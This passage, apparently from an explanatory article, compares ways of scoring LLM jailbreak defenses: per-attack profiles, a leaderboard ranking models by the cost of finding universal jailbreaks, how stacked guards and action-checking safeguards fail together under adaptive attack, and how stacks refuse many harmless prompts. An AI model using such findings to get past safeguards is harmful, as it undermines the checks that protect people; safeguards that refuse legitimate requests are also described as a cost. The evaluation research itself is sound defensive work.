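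Both measures depend on which settings the researchers included. On Mistral, 15 of the 36 bijection settings never worked, which lowers the mean. Among the six settings that share the most effective value of one parameter, the mean is 65.7% and the VSM is only 0.19. Union coverage, like any best-of-K rate, can rise simply because the attack gets more tries. Testing 36 settings gives it 36 tries, and repeating one setting 36 times might also have raised coverage. A fair comparison between defenses needs the same grid of settings for each.

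### Profiles, and a leaderboard with one number

A profile gives a separate success rate for each family of attack and leaves the weighting to the reader. For the invented defenses, the profile is the first three rows of the table. Conley and Chang in effect publish a two-row profile when they report single-prompt and multi-turn rates side by side. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) argues for a similar breakdown for products that stack several defenses, because one coverage figure for the whole product doesn't show which defense stops which threat.

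Splitting 1,000 attempts over ten attack families to produce a profile raises the standard error on a 20% success rate from 1.3 percentage points to 4, so more of the visible differences will be due to chance. A profile can also help attackers decide where to start. For that reason, Scale AI shared its breakdown of each model's results by tactic only with the developers.

The AI Security Leaderboard, which the nonprofit FAR.AI launched in July 2026, instead ranks models by the estimated cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, count a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain, such as biology or cyberattacks. They ran 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks against four models and estimated that an attacker searching this way would spend about $58 to find a universal one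 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost for those two above $14,000.

This ranking stayed the same under other ways of estimating the cost, although the dollar figures changed. When experts assembled 500 jailbreaks by hand, the number of universal ones rose from 63 to 385 for Grok and from 18 to 231 for Gemini, so Grok was still the weaker. Across the ten combinations of these two models with five domains, expert and random success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. However, both searches drew on the same pool of techniques and left out attacks that adapt to the target, so the agreement covers only a narrow range of attackers.

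The single number also leaves out information that a profile would show. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5, but in the other domains the newer model had about as many as before or more. Someone worried about biological weapons would call that an improvement, although random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5. The score also depends on the 75% threshold. A model that answered 70% of harmful requests under every jailbreak would have no universal jailbreaks and would rank beside the strongest models. The score can't separate Claude Fable 5 from GPT-5.6 Sol, because neither failed.

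### Combining defenses that fail to different attacks

Attacks are harder to rank when their success depends on the defense, but this also means that one defense can block attacks another misses. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Mistral 7B, Llama Guard was strong against translated requests and weak against persuasion, and Hidden State Guard was the reverse. If both ran and either could block a request, they would cut the success of translated requests by at least 87% and stop persuasion completely. Combining them would not help against multi-turn attacks, because both were weak against those.

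Success rates against individual defenses don't determine how well two defenses will work together. If an attack has to get past both defense 1 and defense 2 in the invented table, experts would succeed 45% of the time if every attack that beats defense 2 also beats defense 1, but only 25% of the time if the overlap is as small as possible. If the successes are independent, the rates multiply to give 36%.

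*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tested combinations of 15 defenses that work before or after the model. Its published averages suggest that how much a defense adds depends heavily on which defense it is paired with. As output filters, Llama Guard and WildGuard cut attack success by 67.0% and 70.8%. Multiplying the shares of attacks that each lets through predicts a cut of 90.4% for the pair, but the actual cut was 83.7%. A perplexity filter, which blocks text that looks statistically odd, cut success by only 19.2%, and PromptGuard cut it by 54.0%. Together they cut it by 69.6%, more than the 62.8% that multiplication predicts. These are averages over five attacks, so the comparison is rough, but the perplexity filter added more than expected, apparently because it stopped attacks that PromptGuard let through.

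*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they run miss the same actions. One safeguard was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. Of 560 actions that a safeguard should have blocked, two judges each missed 10.5%. Both would have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent, but both missed 5.2%. The text patterns alone missed 13.4%. Combined with one of the judges, they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

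Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers,

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g},$$

where $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the share that all the layers miss and $g$ is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. Two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and a judge with the text patterns 1.8 to 2.1. A layer's own score was a poor guide to what it would add. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, yet they caught nothing new once three judges were already in place. No attacker adapted to these safeguards, and one who knew the patterns could write an action that matches none of them.

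### What an adaptive attacker does to a stack

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (originally titled *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*), Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) used an adaptive attacker, an automated search aimed at each of seven safeguards in turn, and recorded which of 100 harmful requests got through. For each pair of safeguards, they calculated φ (phi), the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. φ is 1 if the two safeguards always fail on the same requests and 0 if their failures are unrelated.

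The first version of the paper reported a positive correlation (φ) between attack successes for all fifteen pairs of safeguards it could measure, from 0.30 to 0.75, and attributed it to the language model that every safeguard wraps. The revision added a control that undermines this explanation. When the search ran twice against the same model with no safeguard, the two sets of successes had a φ of 0.62. The pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding those with the strongest safeguard, a separate guard model. Successes against two different safeguards were therefore about as correlated as successes in two runs against the unprotected model. Most of the shared failure, 71% by one estimate, came from some requests being easier to get answered than others.

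Alotaibi and colleagues also attacked whole stacks of safeguards. A stack of six, without the guard model, let through 57% of requests. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, and 47% of requests beat each of the six separately. They attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to layers interfering with each other.

But chance in the search may explain much of that gap. If two undefended runs each succeed on 74% of requests, with a φ of 0.62 between them, both will succeed on about 67%. Comparing separate runs would therefore predict a 7-point benefit from combining safeguards, even though neither run had one. The gaps for the four pairs that Alotaibi and colleagues attacked were 7 to 9 points. Whatever the cause, separate tests overstated how well these stacks worked, so a developer has to attack the assembled product.

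The strength of the strongest layer also varies with the search used against it. The guard model let through 3% of requests under the first search and 19% under a second one, in which a language model rewrote the prompts. The second search used about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts, so extra effort can't explain the higher rate.

### The cost to legitimate use

A defense that refuses everything has a perfect score under every scoring rule so far. Long, Wang and colleagues, in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, distinguish defenses that make a model refuse more of all requests from defenses that help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Attack success rates can't separate the two, so a robustness score also needs to include how often the model refuses harmless requests, reported as a second number.

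Reporting refusals of harmless prompts matters more when safeguards are stacked, because any one layer can block a request. In Alotaibi and colleagues' test, the full stack of seven safeguards refused 83% of 100 harmless prompts. The undefended model refused 8%, and adding only the guard model raised that to 26%. The full stack let through 2% of attacks, compared with 3% for the guard model alone. Of the stack's 83 refusals, 23 were on prompts that no single safeguard had caused the model to refuse.

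The stacks that CASCADE recommends have much milder side effects. The table gives results on GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model than those used to choose the stacks. Usefulness is the change in how often a judge preferred the model's answers on ordinary questions. False refusals are the share of 250 harmless prompts that the model rejected, which was zero without any defense.

| Stack | Cut in attack success | Usefulness | False refusals |
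|---|---|---|---|
| Most secure (two input filters, a safety reminder, three output filters) | 100.0% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| Most useful (two input filters, two output filters) | 92.3% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| Lightest (two input filters) | 90.4% | −6.3% | 1.2% |

The lightest stack does worst on one measure of legitimate use and best on the other, so the second number also depends on which measure is chosen. The 100% comes from tests against five single-prompt attacks, which the researchers picked because they had succeeded on undefended models. The researchers also chose the best options for each stage before combining stages, and note that two options that do poorly alone might have made a better pair.

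How much refusals should count depends on traffic. Suppose defense 1 refuses 10% of legitimate requests and defense 3 refuses 2%, and a service gets a million legitimate requests for every thousand attacks. With the 90, 9 and 1% weights, defense 1 prevents 24 more successful attacks but refuses 80,000 more legitimate requests, or about 3,300 for each attack it prevents. That many refusals may be justified to prevent help with a weapon, but clearly not to prevent a rude joke.

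### Which rule for which decision

A weighted average is suited to an operator who expects many attacks of limited harm, provided the operator also checks how much the weights can change before a different defense ranks first. For a model that could help someone cause mass casualties, it is better to report the worst case, along with the effort it took to reach it and a list of who tried. A developer deciding what to fix needs a profile of results by attack and the union coverage. A developer deciding which safeguard to add needs tests of the whole stack, including its refusals, because a safeguard's individual score may be a poor guide to how much it adds.

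If a public leaderboard tests models on different attacks, it can use fitted resistances to fill the gaps, provided it shows the misfit next to them. If anyone can submit prompts, equilibrium weights make it harder to lower a rival's score by submitting copies of a prompt that beats it. A plain average is adequate for comparing two versions of one product on an unchanged list of attacks, because the weights, though arbitrary, stay the same.

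There is also a good case for keeping a single number. A buyer has to pick one product, and a profile leaves the weighting to the buyer, who may know less about attacks than the tester does. Several scores also let sellers advertise whichever one favors them. In the invented table, the makers of all three defenses could truthfully advertise first place. A tester can prevent that by fixing one scoring rule and its weights before seeing any results. Publishing the nine success rates under the score adds little work and lets a buyer who expects different attackers apply other weights.
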